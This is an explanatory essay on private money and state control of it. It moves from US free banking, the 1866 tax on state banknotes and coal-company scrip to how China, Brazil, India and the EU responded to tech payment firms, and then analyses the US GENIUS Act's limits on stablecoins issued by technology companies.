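Free banking deprived state politicians of a source of favours but gave state governments buyers for their bonds. New York's law accepted bonds of the United States, New York and other approved states as backing for banknotes, according to Holdsworth's *Free Banking System*. To meet public demand for more notes, banks had to buy more bonds, which helped governments borrow more cheaply.

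The benefit often went to other states. Illinois farmers and shopkeepers who held notes backed by Southern bonds were supporting the credit of governments their state would soon be fighting.

State governments also taxed banks and earned dividends from bank shares. Before the Civil War, this income averaged about a fifth of state revenue, but in New York it exceeded 10 per cent in only one decade. Bodenhorn thinks this was partly because New York had relatively few banks, and that the Regency's legislators may also have been reluctant to tax banks their own supporters owned.

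### The federal takeover

The federal government had no paper currency of its own before the Civil War, and by law it made and accepted payments only in gold and silver. At the end of 1861 the state banks stopped redeeming their notes in coin. In February 1862 Congress authorised notes, known as greenbacks, that creditors had to accept and the Treasury did not have to redeem in coin on demand. Congress eventually allowed 450 million dollars of them, including 50 million held in reserve. Borrowing the other 400 million at 5 per cent, the lowest rate on the bonds that holders could exchange greenbacks for, would have cost 20 million dollars a year in interest.

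The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 then created banks with federal charters. These worked much like free banks, but only federal bonds could back their notes. The notes were still private money, since private companies issued them and earned the interest, but they were much safer because the government promised to redeem them if the bank could not.

Few state banks switched to federal charters at first. Congress initially taxed state banknotes lightly, mostly at 1 per cent a year. In March 1865 it passed a 10 per cent tax, effective August 1866, on the state banknotes that any bank paid out. The free bank in the earlier example earned 6,000 dollars a year on 100,000 dollars of notes. Paying out those notes would now have cost it 10,000 dollars in tax, leaving a loss of 4,000 dollars before its other costs.

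The Veazie Bank, chartered by Maine, paid the tax under protest and sued the collector, Fenno. It argued that this was a direct tax, which the Constitution required Congress to divide among the states by population, and that Congress could not destroy a right Maine had granted. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). The majority held that direct taxes were essentially taxes on land and on people as such, while this one fell on notes, which were contracts the bank made for profit, much like a railroad's tickets.

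The bank also complained that the 10 per cent tax was so high that Congress must have meant to drive its notes out of circulation. The Court answered that oppressive taxes were a matter for voters, not judges. It went further, saying that because Congress had undertaken to provide a currency for the whole country, it could restrict the circulation of any notes "not issued under its own authority".

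Two justices dissented, pointing out that a bank's notes are its debts, so a tax on them was not a tax on property. In their view, Congress was really taxing the states' power to create banks, which it had left alone for more than three-quarters of a century. About ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the majority's reasoning to uphold the same tax on notes issued by towns and cities.

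### War finance, uniformity or federal power

War finance best explains the government's first steps toward replacing private banknotes. Congress created the national banks when it urgently needed to borrow, and it required them to hold federal bonds. Selgin points out in his Cato Institute essay that these bonds were not especially safe in early 1863, when the Union was suffering serious defeats. A government concerned mainly with protecting noteholders might have allowed a wider range of assets.

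It explains the tax less directly, since the tax took effect more than a year after the fighting ended. Selgin adds that the Treasury had enough buyers for its bonds, because many people were applying to open national banks. He thinks Congress feared that adding national banknotes to the state banks' notes would cause inflation, so it taxed the state notes to make room for the national ones. That is still a financial motive, but the concern was the total amount of money.

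The desire for a uniform currency was genuine, but it seems a weaker reason for the tax. Selgin estimates that discounts on state notes averaged less than 1 per cent by 1863, so the tax would have had little to correct. He attributes the par value of national banknotes to a clause in the 1864 Act that required every national bank to accept the others' notes at face value. In principle, the same requirement could have brought state notes closer to par, although Congress would have found it much harder to impose on state banks.

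*Veazie* is the clearest statement of federal authority, but Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote it, was hardly neutral, since he had promoted the national banks as Treasury secretary during the war. His account of the laws also suggests that Congress had no settled plan to abolish state notes. It taxed them lightly in 1863 and turned against them only after the country had enough national currency. Federal control of the currency therefore looks more like a result of war finance than its original purpose.

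Selgin doubts that the change did more good than harm. He argues that it left the South short of banks and credit after the war. Tying banknotes to the supply of federal bonds also kept the currency from growing when people needed more, especially at harvest time, and he partly blames this for the financial panics of the following decades. But noteholders no longer had to worry about the bank that issued their notes, a security that even the best state systems had only partly achieved.

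### Many small issuers and one dominant issuer

The free-banking era is better evidence on the stability of private money than on the power of a dominant issuer. Most of the hundreds of free banks were small and local. The average free bank in New York had about one two-hundredth of the Second Bank's capital, and a person who distrusted one bank's notes could often use another's. A free bank's failure hurt its noteholders, but no free bank could decide who was allowed to sell goods across the country or make its notes the only way to pay.

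The Second Bank is closer to a modern platform in scale, but it did not sell people their groceries or employ most of the people who used its notes. Companies that issued scrip were small, but they often controlled their users' jobs, homes and shops as well as their money.

### Company scrip

Mining companies in remote areas built their own towns because there was nowhere else for workers to live. In the early 1920s, 65 to 80 per cent of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in most of the Midwest, according to Boyd's *The Company Town*. Scrip was paper or metal tokens that a miner could draw between paydays and spend at the company store. On payday the company deducted the scrip from the miner's wages and paid the rest in cash. Like the prepaid credit that AI firms now sell, scrip could be spent only with its issuer,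 but miners received it as an advance on their pay.

Scrip reduced companies' need for cash and their losses to payroll thieves, and it ensured that the store was paid, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia. In West Virginia in 1908, miners who needed cash before payday could sell scrip to saloons and independent shops for only 65 to 85 per cent of its face value. Most companies banned this trade. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, warns that these discounts do not show how much the company store overcharged, because miners often sold scrip to pay for services that the company did not provide.

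Fishback found that miners generally did not owe the company store money and that its prices were usually similar to those at independent shops nearby. This contradicts the usual story that companies paid miners in scrip, overcharged them at the only shop in town and kept them in debt. In a federal commission's 1922 survey, company stores charged 4.2 per cent more than independent shops in southern West Virginia and 7 per cent more in Alabama. Food took about 45 per cent of a family's budget in southern West Virginia, so a 4.2 per cent difference in food prices cost the family roughly 2 per cent of its spending. Transport costs explain some of the higher prices in isolated towns.

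Fishback thinks that competition between mines protected the miners. If a company overcharged them, they could move to another mine, so the company had to lower its prices or pay more. During one boom, a mine owner cut store prices "to the bone" to attract workers. Companies had less reason to offer good terms when jobs were scarce, and Fishback accepts that conditions varied with the labour market.

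Boyd used the commission's figures to compare whole districts. He found that food cost up to 15 per cent less in places such as Illinois and Ohio, where few miners lived in company towns, and that real incomes in Illinois were about 70 per cent higher. He suggests that miners moved easily between mines within a district but not between districts. If so, competition could have kept one West Virginia mine from charging much more than its neighbour while still leaving all the miners there worse off than those in Illinois.

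His comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from company towns, because Illinois miners also had much stronger unions and his price index covers only food. Employers could also have power over wages without owning the town. Rubens (2022), in *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, treats late nineteenth-century Illinois coal mining as a textbook case of employers' power in the labour market.

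Some stores were important to their owners' profits. In the 1910 census, many mine operators reported that their coal income did not cover their costs and that they survived on sales to their workers. At the Stonega mines in Virginia, the stores' net profits were 10 to 15 per cent of sales from 1910 to 1915 and later averaged about 6 per cent. Miners there paid for at least 85 per cent of what they bought with coupons or on account. But the stores charged the same prices in cash and scrip, so miners had little reason to save cash to spend there.

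Prices also don't measure the power a company had during a dispute. Boyd describes leases that let companies evict tenants with about five days' notice, which they did during strikes. Some owners kept out peddlers and deliveries from other shops. A striking miner could therefore lose his wages, his house and his store credit at once. Scrip made him more dependent on the company, but most of the company's power over him came from the other things it owned, such as his house and the store.

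Britain banned the payment of wages in goods, known as the truck system, in 1831. *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain* (Tan, 2011) argues that the government did so partly to protect its own seigniorage, because workers paid in scrip needed less official money. Coal firms were still issuing scrip in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when it was worth at least 9 to 24 per cent as much as the notes of England's country banks or of Scotland's banks. In some areas it made up 38 per cent of all wages.

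## What did other governments do when technology firms came to run payments?

Other governments mostly let technology firms keep their payment apps but took control of the money behind the apps or the network that moved it. The Chinese authorities did this after Alipay and WeChat Pay already handled more than nine in ten mobile payments, and it took them years. Brazil's central bank stopped WhatsApp's payment service eight days after its launch and had a public network running within five months. India's state-backed network is older than most of the private apps that use it, but two of those apps now start 77 per cent of its payments. The European Union has limited private tokens in foreign currencies and is still negotiating over a digital currency of its own.

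In China, Brazil and India the firms wanted to move existing money, and unlike Libra, none proposed a new unit of money. But Alipay and WeChat Pay held so much of their users' money that they came close to issuing money themselves.

### China: taking over the balances

Alipay started in 2004 as a service for Taobao, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba, where buyers and sellers had little reason to trust each other. The buyer paid Alipay, which held the money until the goods arrived and then paid the seller. Tencent added payments to its messaging app WeChat in 2013. By mid-2020 Alipay handled about 55 per cent of mobile payments made through non-bank companies, and Tencent about 39 per cent. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, handled 118 trillion yuan of payments in the year to June 2020, more than China's annual output.

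People left money in the apps and used it to pay shops and friends, who often left it there too. Strangers accepted these balances at par, so they were effectively private money. The companies deposited their customers' money in commercial banks and kept the interest. Some smaller payment companies had also spent their customers' money.

In January 2017 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, told payment companies to start moving these balances into accounts that it controlled. They moved about a fifth at first and had to move everything by January 2019. The total was then more than a trillion yuan, or roughly 150 billion dollars, about twice the amount of USDC in circulation in the autumn of 2026. If banks had paid 3 per cent interest on a trillion yuan, the companies would have earned 30 billion yuan a year. The central bank paid no interest until August 2019 and 0.35 per cent after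 that, or 3.5 billion yuan a year on the same sum.

The Chinese state therefore took most of the seigniorage without banning the product. It also made the balances safer, because public money now backed every yuan in the apps. The Libra Association had hoped that central banks would one day hold its reserve, and China's central bank imposed much the same arrangement on Alipay and Tencent.

The central bank also changed how payments were routed. Alipay used to hold accounts at many banks. When a customer of one bank paid a shop that used another, Alipay took the money into its account at the first bank and paid the shop from its account at the second. No money passed between the banks, and neither they nor the central bank could follow the payment from buyer to seller. From the end of June 2018, all such payments had to go through NetsUnion, a new clearing house. Bodies linked to the central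 bank own the largest stake in it, and Alipay and Tencent's payment company hold just under 10 per cent each.

### China: stopping Ant's share sale

Ant had also become a large lender. By June 2020 it had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses, many offered at the moment of payment, but it held only about 2 per cent on its own books. Ant earned fees for finding borrowers, while banks and other investors bore nearly all the losses if those borrowers failed to repay. Critics of mixing banking with commerce fear this conflict of interest.

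Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise at least 34 billion dollars, which would have been the largest share sale in history at the time. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai comparing Chinese banks to pawnshops and attacking international rules on bank capital. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Applied to all of Ant's loans, this would have required the company to fund about 645 billion yuan itself instead of about 43 billion. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November.

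The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision himself. The timing suggests that the speech mattered, but regulators are unlikely to have written the lending rules in the nine days after it, and they had already published rules for financial conglomerates in September. They seem to have had a genuine case against Ant's lending, but to have acted on it abruptly, after investors had ordered their shares, because Ma had embarrassed them.

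The restructuring took more than two years. In April 2021 Ant agreed to apply to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, to separate its loans from its payment service and to shrink Yu'e Bao, a money market fund inside Alipay that had briefly been the largest in the world. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent. That July regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, or nearly a billion dollars, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about 79 billion dollars. The cancelled share sale would have valued the company at more than 300 billion.

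Alipay and WeChat Pay nevertheless kept their users. The central bank had been studying a digital yuan, public money for phones, since 2014. It sped up this work after the Libra announcement and began trials in several cities in 2020. Mu Changchun, the official in charge, said in 2021 that the digital yuan would serve as a backup if something went wrong at Alipay or WeChat Pay. By November 2025 people had spent a total of about 16.7 trillion yuan through it, while non-bank companies were handling more than 300 trillion yuan of payments a year.

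### Brazil: eight days of WhatsApp

On 15 June 2020 Facebook launched payments in WhatsApp, its messaging app, in Brazil, the first country where anyone could use them. About 120 million Brazilians had the app. Users linked a bank card and sent money in a chat for free, while businesses paid 3.99 per cent of each sale. The money stayed in bank accounts and moved over the Visa and Mastercard networks, so Facebook would have provided only the payment interface.

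On 23 June Brazil's central bank ordered Visa and Mastercard to suspend the service. It wanted to assess the effect on competition and on the payment system before the service grew, and it threatened the two networks with penalties if they carried on. Brazil's competition authority also blocked Facebook's partnership with Cielo, the country's largest card processor, but lifted that order a week later. Eight months earlier, American officials had pressured the same two networks over Libra. In Brazil the pressure came as a published order with reasons, which the companies could have contested.

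The central bank also had an interest of its own, an instant payment system that it had been working on since 2018 and launched as Pix on 16 November 2020. A customer pays by entering the recipient's phone number, e-mail address or tax number in a banking app. The central bank's directory links this to an account, and the money moves between the two banks' balances at the central bank within seconds, at any hour. Pix is free for individuals. Every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts had to offer it, so most Brazilians with a bank account found it in an app they already had.

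WhatsApp got its approval on 30 March 2021, nine months after the suspension. A Facebook subsidiary received a licence to start payments but not to hold customers' money, and transfers between friends began in May. Payments to businesses did not begin until 2023. By then Pix had become the usual way to pay. In 2024 it carried more than 63 billion payments, more than credit and debit cards combined.

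The suspension looks like self-protection, since the central bank held back a competitor while finishing its own product. Nobody can know how WhatsApp would have done with a five-month lead over Pix. But the bank's worry about competition was reasonable. Most of the country used WhatsApp, so it could have become the usual way to pay before any rival had a chance. It would have charged shops nearly 4 per cent, whereas receiving a Pix payment usually costs them well under 1 per cent. Pix is also open to WhatsApp's competitors on equal terms, unlike WhatsApp's own service.

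In July 2025 the United States trade representative took up the complaint, opening an investigation into Brazilian trade practices that included favouring a government payment service over private ones.

### India: an open network and a concentrated market

India built its public network first. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) began as a pilot with 21 banks in April 2016, according to the government's press office. Banks own its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), and the central bank oversees it. UPI now carries more than four-fifths of the country's digital payments by number.

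A customer opens an app, chooses a recipient and enters a PIN. The app passes the instruction through a partner bank to NPCI, which tells the customer's bank to debit the payment and the recipient's bank to credit it. The app company never holds the money. Customers can pay people who use any other app, and can switch apps without changing banks. The two largest apps are PhonePe, owned by the American retailer Walmart, and Google Pay. Both operate at the lowest of the five steps from paying to issuing.

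Because of this design, no one could lose their savings if PhonePe failed. But the design did not keep the market open, and by October 2020 PhonePe and Google Pay each had about 40 per cent of UPI payments. In November NPCI announced a cap on each app's share and, on the same day, allowed WhatsApp to offer UPI to a limited number of users. NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure* sets the cap at 30 per cent of the total number of UPI payments over the previous three months. The cap took effect on 1 January 2021, and apps already above it had two years to comply. Deccan Chronicle's *NPCI extends 30% UPI market share deadline for 3rd party apps* notes that banks' own apps are exempt.

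NPCI has never enforced the market-share cap on the two leaders. In December 2022 it extended their deadline to the end of 2024, and in December 2024 it extended it again to 31 December 2026. Reuters' sources said in 2024 that NPCI did not want to hold back UPI's growth and wanted to give other apps time to catch up, according to The Paypers' *India scales UPI market share cap deadline by two more years*. A third postponement is likely but not decided, and would probably be shorter than the earlier ones, Kawale reported on 30 November in Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026).

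| Share of UPI payments by number | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Both | 85.1% | 77.0% |

Google Pay would fall below 30 per cent within a year if it kept losing users at this rate. PhonePe would need more than eleven years, and its share is still higher than when NPCI announced the cap.

An app that reaches the cap can't sign up new users, but its existing users carry on as before. This avoids cutting off hundreds of millions of people, but it means the cap reduces an app's share very slowly. Even if PhonePe's payments stopped growing, payments on all the other apps would have to almost double before its share fell to 30 per cent. PhonePe's existing users would probably make more payments each year, so the wait would be longer.

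Part of the problem is that newcomers can hardly make money. Since January 2020 Indian law has barred banks and apps from charging shops for UPI payments, so a small app has no fee income to spend on finding customers, while Google and Walmart can afford to wait. *UPI MDR charges from October 15* (Trivedi, 2026) reported that the government planned to bring back a fee of 0.4 per cent on payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees from 15 October 2026, so a shop would have paid 20 rupees on a 5,000-rupee sale. Two days before the start, NPCI postponed the fee until after Diwali, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026), and the fee had not returned by the end of November. A person with knowledge of the talks told Business Standard that the cap would have been easier to decide if the fee had been in place. But the fee might not help small apps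 much, since the two largest apps would presumably collect most of the apps' share of it.

PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, denies that his company is keeping anyone out. He told a conference in October that UPI has 450 million users and that 600 million more people have yet to join. His co-founder Rahul Chari calls the risk of a big app failing a solved engineering problem, because users could move to another app. Chari's argument is fairly strong, since UPI does let people switch. Nigam's is weaker, because if any newcomer could easily win those 600 million people, PhonePe's share should have fallen by more than 2.6 points in two years.

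Foreign ownership has also become a political issue. The opposition politician Randeep Surjewala argued that the government should have charged the dominant foreign companies 50 to 100 million dollars a year to take part in UPI, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026).

India's central bank has been much tougher with a company that did hold deposits. Paytm, a payment app, owned a large part of a small bank, Paytm Payments Bank, which also processed the app's UPI payments. In January 2024, after the bank had repeatedly failed to follow its rules, the central bank barred it from taking new deposits. The app survived by moving its UPI business to other banks, but its share of UPI payments fell from about 13 per cent to about 8, and many of its users went to PhonePe and Google Pay. The action therefore increased concentration in a market that NPCI was trying to open up.

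### Europe: a ceiling on foreign-currency tokens

No technology firm ever ran a large share of European payments. The foreign companies that matter most are Visa and Mastercard. International card networks handled about 61 per cent of card payments in the euro area in 2022, according to the European Central Bank. Facebook's coin, Libra, had no users, but it led the European Union to legislate pre-emptively. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and its rules on stablecoins took effect in June 2024.

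MiCA divides stablecoins by what they are tied to. Only a bank or a licensed electronic money company may issue a token tied to one official currency, and it must redeem the token at par at any time and pay no interest. A token tied to a basket, as Libra first was, needs a separate authorisation. Central banks can veto this authorisation, a power they lacked in 2019. National authorities must refuse authorisation if the ECB, or another central bank whose currency is involved, objects that the token would threaten monetary policy, the payment system or monetary sovereignty.

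MiCA also limits how much some tokens can be used for payments. The limit applies to basket tokens and to tokens in a currency from outside the union, such as the dollar. If payments with such a token in one currency area average more than a million transactions and more than 200 million euros a day over a quarter, the issuer must stop creating new tokens. It then has 40 working days to give its supervisor a plan for getting back under the limit. Trading the token for other currencies or crypto-assets mostly does not count.

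A million payments a day is small in an area where people make more than 200 million card payments a day. But the ceiling applies only when an issuer passes both thresholds. If the average payment were 20 euros, the token could reach almost 10 million payments a day before the ceiling applied. At 200 euros or more, it would apply at about a million. The ceiling also stops only the issue of new tokens. Existing ones can keep circulating, and demand might push their price slightly above par.

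For now the licence requirement matters more than the ceiling, because people use dollar stablecoins mainly to trade cryptocurrencies. Circle got a French licence in July 2024. Tether, whose USDT is the largest stablecoin, did not seek one, and the big exchanges stopped offering USDT to European customers.

Facebook could still have issued a euro coin under these rules, because tokens in euros have no ceiling. But MiCA treats platform power as a reason for closer supervision. Regulators class a token as "significant" if it meets at least three of seven criteria, which include having more than 10 million holders and having an issuer that is a "gatekeeper", the union's legal term for a dominant online platform. A significant issuer has to hold more capital and answer to the European Banking Authority. Scholz's 2019 principle that currency does not belong in private hands did not become law.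 MiCA protects the euro as the unit of account but lets licensed companies issue tokens in it.

### The digital euro

A digital euro would be public money that ordinary people could spend from a phone. In September 2018 Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, wrote that the bank had no plans to issue one. Facebook announced Libra nine months later, and Benoît Cœuré, a member of the ECB's board who led the G7's work on stablecoins, called it a wake-up call. The ECB published its first full report on a digital euro in October 2020.

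Libra explains why the digital euro project started better than it explains why the project continued. Libra, by then renamed Diem, sold its assets in January 2022, yet the European Commission proposed a law for the digital euro in June 2023. By 2026 the main argument for the project was about the United States. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026), the project aims to make the euro area less dependent on American credit cards at a time of worsening relations across the Atlantic. Falling use of cash was another reason, unrelated to Facebook.

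The European Parliament's economic committee approved its draft by 43 votes to 14 on 23 June 2026. Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation* summarises the text. Banks and financial technology companies would distribute the digital euro, which would pay no interest and cost users nothing. On the ECB's advice, the Commission would limit how much each person could hold. Companies could not keep any for more than 24 hours.

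These limits address a danger that officials had seen in Libra, that people would move their deposits out of banks. The ECB has used a limit of 3,000 euros per person in its studies. If 300 million people each moved that much out of their bank accounts, banks would lose 900 billion euros of deposits. A safe public coin would make it even easier to flee a weak bank, because nobody would doubt the issuer.

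Three right-wing groups challenged the committee's decision, but on 9 July the full Parliament voted by 416 to 169 to open talks with the member states, according to the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026). The talks began on 13 July, according to Bonini's *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reported that on 10 November Piero Cipollone, the ECB board member in charge of the project, urged lawmakers to finish by the end of the year.

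The negotiators gave up at 4:30 a.m. on 19 November, after more than 14 hours in what might have been the last session, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026), an Italian report that draws on the news agency ANSA. They could not agree on how to treat people under foreign sanctions that the union does not recognise. For instance, the United States has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and American card companies cannot serve them even in Europe. In June, Sky TG24's *Euro digitale, dalle norme anti-Usa ai servizi base gratis* (2026) reported that the committee's text included protection against American sanctions. Negotiators also disagreed over what shops would pay and how banks and payment companies would share the cost.

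The talks were still open on 3 December and focused mainly on costs and limits, according to Zazoom's *Euro digitale a rischio flop* (2026). Basis Desk's *ECB Sets 2027 Digital Euro Pilot in Progress Report* (2026) reported that the ECB has scheduled a pilot with 36 payment providers for the second half of 2027. If the law passes by the end of 2026, the ECB could issue the first digital euros in 2029, ten years after Libra was announced.

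### Acting early and acting late

| | Firms' share when the state acted | What the state did | Public network | What the firms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alipay and WeChat Pay: about 94% of non-bank mobile payments by 2020 | Took over balances and clearing, stopped Ant's share sale, restructured Ant | Clearing house from 2017, digital yuan trials from 2020 | The apps and nearly all their users |
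| Brazil | WhatsApp: almost none, after eight days | Suspended the service, then licensed it | Pix, from November 2020 | The right to start payments |
| India | PhonePe and Google Pay: about 80% | Announced a 30% cap and postponed it twice | UPI, from 2016 | The apps and 77% of UPI payments |
| European Union | Libra: none | Objected to Libra, then limited basket and foreign-currency tokens | Digital euro, 2029 at the earliest | The right to issue euro tokens under licence |

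Acting early was much easier for the state. Brazil's central bank needed one order to two card networks, and few people relied on the service yet. The Chinese authorities needed two years to take over the balances and another two to restructure Ant, and they destroyed a great deal of shareholders' wealth in the process. India's experience suggests that a government with less power than China's has trouble shrinking an app people already depend on, as NPCI keeps postponing its deadlines.

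WhatsApp's payment service faced early limits in both India and Brazil. In India, NPCI capped its number of users from 2020 until the end of 2024. By then PhonePe and Google Pay had long dominated the market, and WhatsApp's share was under 1 per cent. The cap hurt WhatsApp, but it protected the two leaders more than it protected competition. In Brazil, the market went to a public network that every large bank had to offer.

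A public payment network matters, but when it arrives and who offers it to users seem to matter more. Brazilian banks had to put Pix in their own apps. Indian banks' apps attracted few users, which left the market for payment apps to two companies with money to spend on rewards. The digital yuan reached people who already had two apps that worked well, and most have had little reason to switch. The digital euro will face a similar difficulty, because Europeans already pay easily by card. Its advantage over the digital yuan is that the proposed law would require many shops to accept it.

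Europe is also the clearest exception to the rule that early action works. Its governments objected to Libra within a month of its announcement and never had to dismantle anything, but they had no payment network to offer instead. Seven years later, American companies still process most of the euro area's card payments.

Governments were strictest about who could hold and create money. China made payment firms keep customer balances at the central bank, Brazil licensed WhatsApp to start payments but not to hold money, and in India Paytm lost its bank but kept its app. Governments did much less to regulate the apps themselves, through which companies still choose which services users see and collect data on what they buy. Chinese regulators told Ant in 2021 to give up its monopoly on such information, but neither Brazil's Pix nor India's UPI stops a company from gathering information from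 the payments its app starts. Critics of Facebook's Calibra wallet had objected to this kind of data collection in 2019.

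## What do United States rules now let a technology firm issue?

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, lets approved companies issue dollar stablecoins. No American statute previously set conditions for issuing one, so officials could stop Diem in 2021 without refusing it a licence. Under the Act, a publicly traded company whose main business is not finance also needs the unanimous agreement of three senior officials. An American company whose shares are not publicly traded generally does not need that agreement, even if it is a technology firm with hundreds of millions of users. Any technology firm may also pay people in a stablecoin that another company issues, as Meta has done since April 2026.

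### Who may issue a stablecoin

Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a "payment stablecoin" as a token on a blockchain or similar shared ledger that people use for payment and that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Only a "permitted" issuer may create one in the United States. That can be a subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union, or a company that the Comptroller of the Currency or a state regulator has approved. Anyone who knowingly takes part in unlicensed issuance faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to five years in prison.

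The state licence suits small issuers. Once a company has more than 10 billion dollars in tokens outstanding, it has 360 days to move to federal oversight, unless it gets a waiver or stops issuing new tokens until it is back under the limit. A large platform would outgrow the state licence quickly, since 100 million users with 100 dollars each would hold 10 billion. The federal licence has no size limit, whereas the European Union caps payments in dollar tokens.

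Federal regulators must decide on a complete application within 120 days, or it is approved automatically. They can refuse it only if they find the applicant's plans unsafe or unsound. Silvergate had no such protection in 2021, when the Federal Reserve could leave it waiting.

A permitted issuer may do little except issue and redeem tokens, manage the reserve and hold tokens for customers. A technology firm would therefore have to issue its coin through a separate subsidiary. The limit applies mainly to the subsidiary, so the parent company can go on selling advertising or software. The Bank Holding Company Act, by contrast, restricts the business of a bank's owner.

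The definition of a payment stablecoin excludes Libra's first design, because the value of a Libra would have moved with a basket of currencies. The Act therefore offers no licence to a company that wants to set its own unit of account. The definition also excludes balances kept on a company's own database, such as a Venmo balance or prepaid credit for an AI service. Alipay's balances became private money in China without a shared ledger. An American firm that built something similar would be subject mainly to state laws on money transmission, not to the rule about the three officials.

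### The reserve

An issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserve for every dollar of tokens. The U.S. Congress allows issuers to hold this reserve in cash, balances at the Federal Reserve, bank deposits they can withdraw at any time, and treasury securities that mature within 93 days. They may also lend cash overnight against treasury securities, or buy government money market funds that hold only these assets. They cannot pledge the reserve for their own borrowing, with narrow exceptions such as raising cash to meet redemptions.

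Each month the issuer must publish what the reserve contains. An accounting firm examines the report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. They face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false report. An issuer with more than 50 billion dollars of tokens in circulation must also publish audited annual accounts, unless it already reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets.

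These rules close several gaps that the President's Working Group described in November 2021. For example, only a regulator can now impose a discretionary limit on redemptions, so issuers can no longer choose to postpone them.

Regulators must also write rules on how much of its reserve an issuer can keep in one bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held about 8 per cent of the reserve for Circle's USDC. If Circle had spread that deposit evenly over ten banks, the failure of one would have put only about 0.8 per cent of the reserve in doubt.

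Stablecoin issuers may hold little capital beyond their reserves. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Act exempts them from bank capital standards. Regulators must write tailored standards instead, but these cannot require more capital than an issuer needs to keep operating. The Act also does not change who is eligible for Federal Reserve accounts, so a new issuer gains no right to one, and it creates no lender of last resort for stablecoins.

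### The ban on interest

No issuer may pay holders interest or yield, in cash, tokens or anything else of value, "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of its stablecoin. The ban does not mention the issuer's affiliates or partners, so an exchange that receives part of the reserve income from the issuer can try to pass that income on to customers as a reward.

A stricter amendment before the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record, would have extended the ban to affiliates, covered indirect payments and rewards, and dropped the word "solely". The enacted law contains none of these changes.

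Banks worry that rewards on stablecoins could draw deposits away from them. The American Bankers Association attacked the treatment of yield in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's (OCC) rules within hours of the agency finishing them on 21 October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026). Such a quick reaction to a 721-page document suggests that the OCC left more room for rewards than banks wanted.

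A technology platform can profit from a coin without issuing it. Suppose an issuer has 10 billion dollars of tokens in circulation, earns 4 per cent on the reserve and gives half of that income to the platform that distributes them. The platform receives 200 million dollars a year, enough to pay for a 2 per cent discount on 10 billion dollars of purchases. Coinbase already has a roughly similar deal with Circle. A discount on purchases is also harder to call interest than a payment on a balance, because the customer has to spend money to get it.

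### The unanimous vote

Under section 4(a)(12) of the Act (12 U.S.C. 5903(a)(12)), a "public company" that is not "predominantly engaged" in financial activities may not issue a payment stablecoin unless the Stablecoin Certification Review Committee approves unanimously. The same rule applies to its "wholly or majority owned subsidiaries or affiliates". The committee consists of the treasury secretary, who chairs it, and the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's chair can delegate the seat to the vice chair for supervision. The committee normally decides by a two-thirds vote, but here any one member can block an application.

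The committee must make three findings:

1. The coin will not pose a material risk to the safety of the banking system, to the financial stability of the United States or to the fund that insures bank deposits.
2. The company will not, unless the customer consents, use personal information from stablecoin payments to target, personalise or rank advertising or other content, sell it to anyone, or share it outside its own group.
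3. The company and its affiliates will obey the Act's ban on tying, which forbids an issuer to make its services conditional on the customer buying another paid product or avoiding a competitor's.

Congress evidently had Libra in mind when it required these findings. The finding on stability addresses the worry about a run on a coin with hundreds of millions of holders, and the finding on data addresses the complaint that Facebook would learn what people bought. But an exception for customers who consent weakens the data rule, as it did Calibra's promise in 2019. The rule also lets the company share the information within its own group, and does not mention using it to decide whom to lend to or to train AI models.

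The tying rule seems too narrow to stop platforms from steering customers into their own coin, a practice Brummer feared in 2019. A discount for paying with the coin does not force anyone to buy anything. A marketplace that accepted only its own coin would come closer to tying, but a lawyer could argue that a token sold at par is not an "additional paid product". The committee does not have to make a finding on competition as such, so it could approve a coin that would make a dominant platform harder to challenge.

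The committee has to be satisfied that a coin is not dangerous, so opponents do not have to show that it is. Section 4(a)(12) sets no deadline for the vote and does not require the committee to explain a refusal. When the same committee rejects a state's stablecoin rules, it has to give written reasons, and the state can eventually appeal to a federal court. A technology firm could probably still sue under general administrative law. Its position would be closer to Diem's than an ordinary applicant's is, although the law now states the questions officials have to answer.

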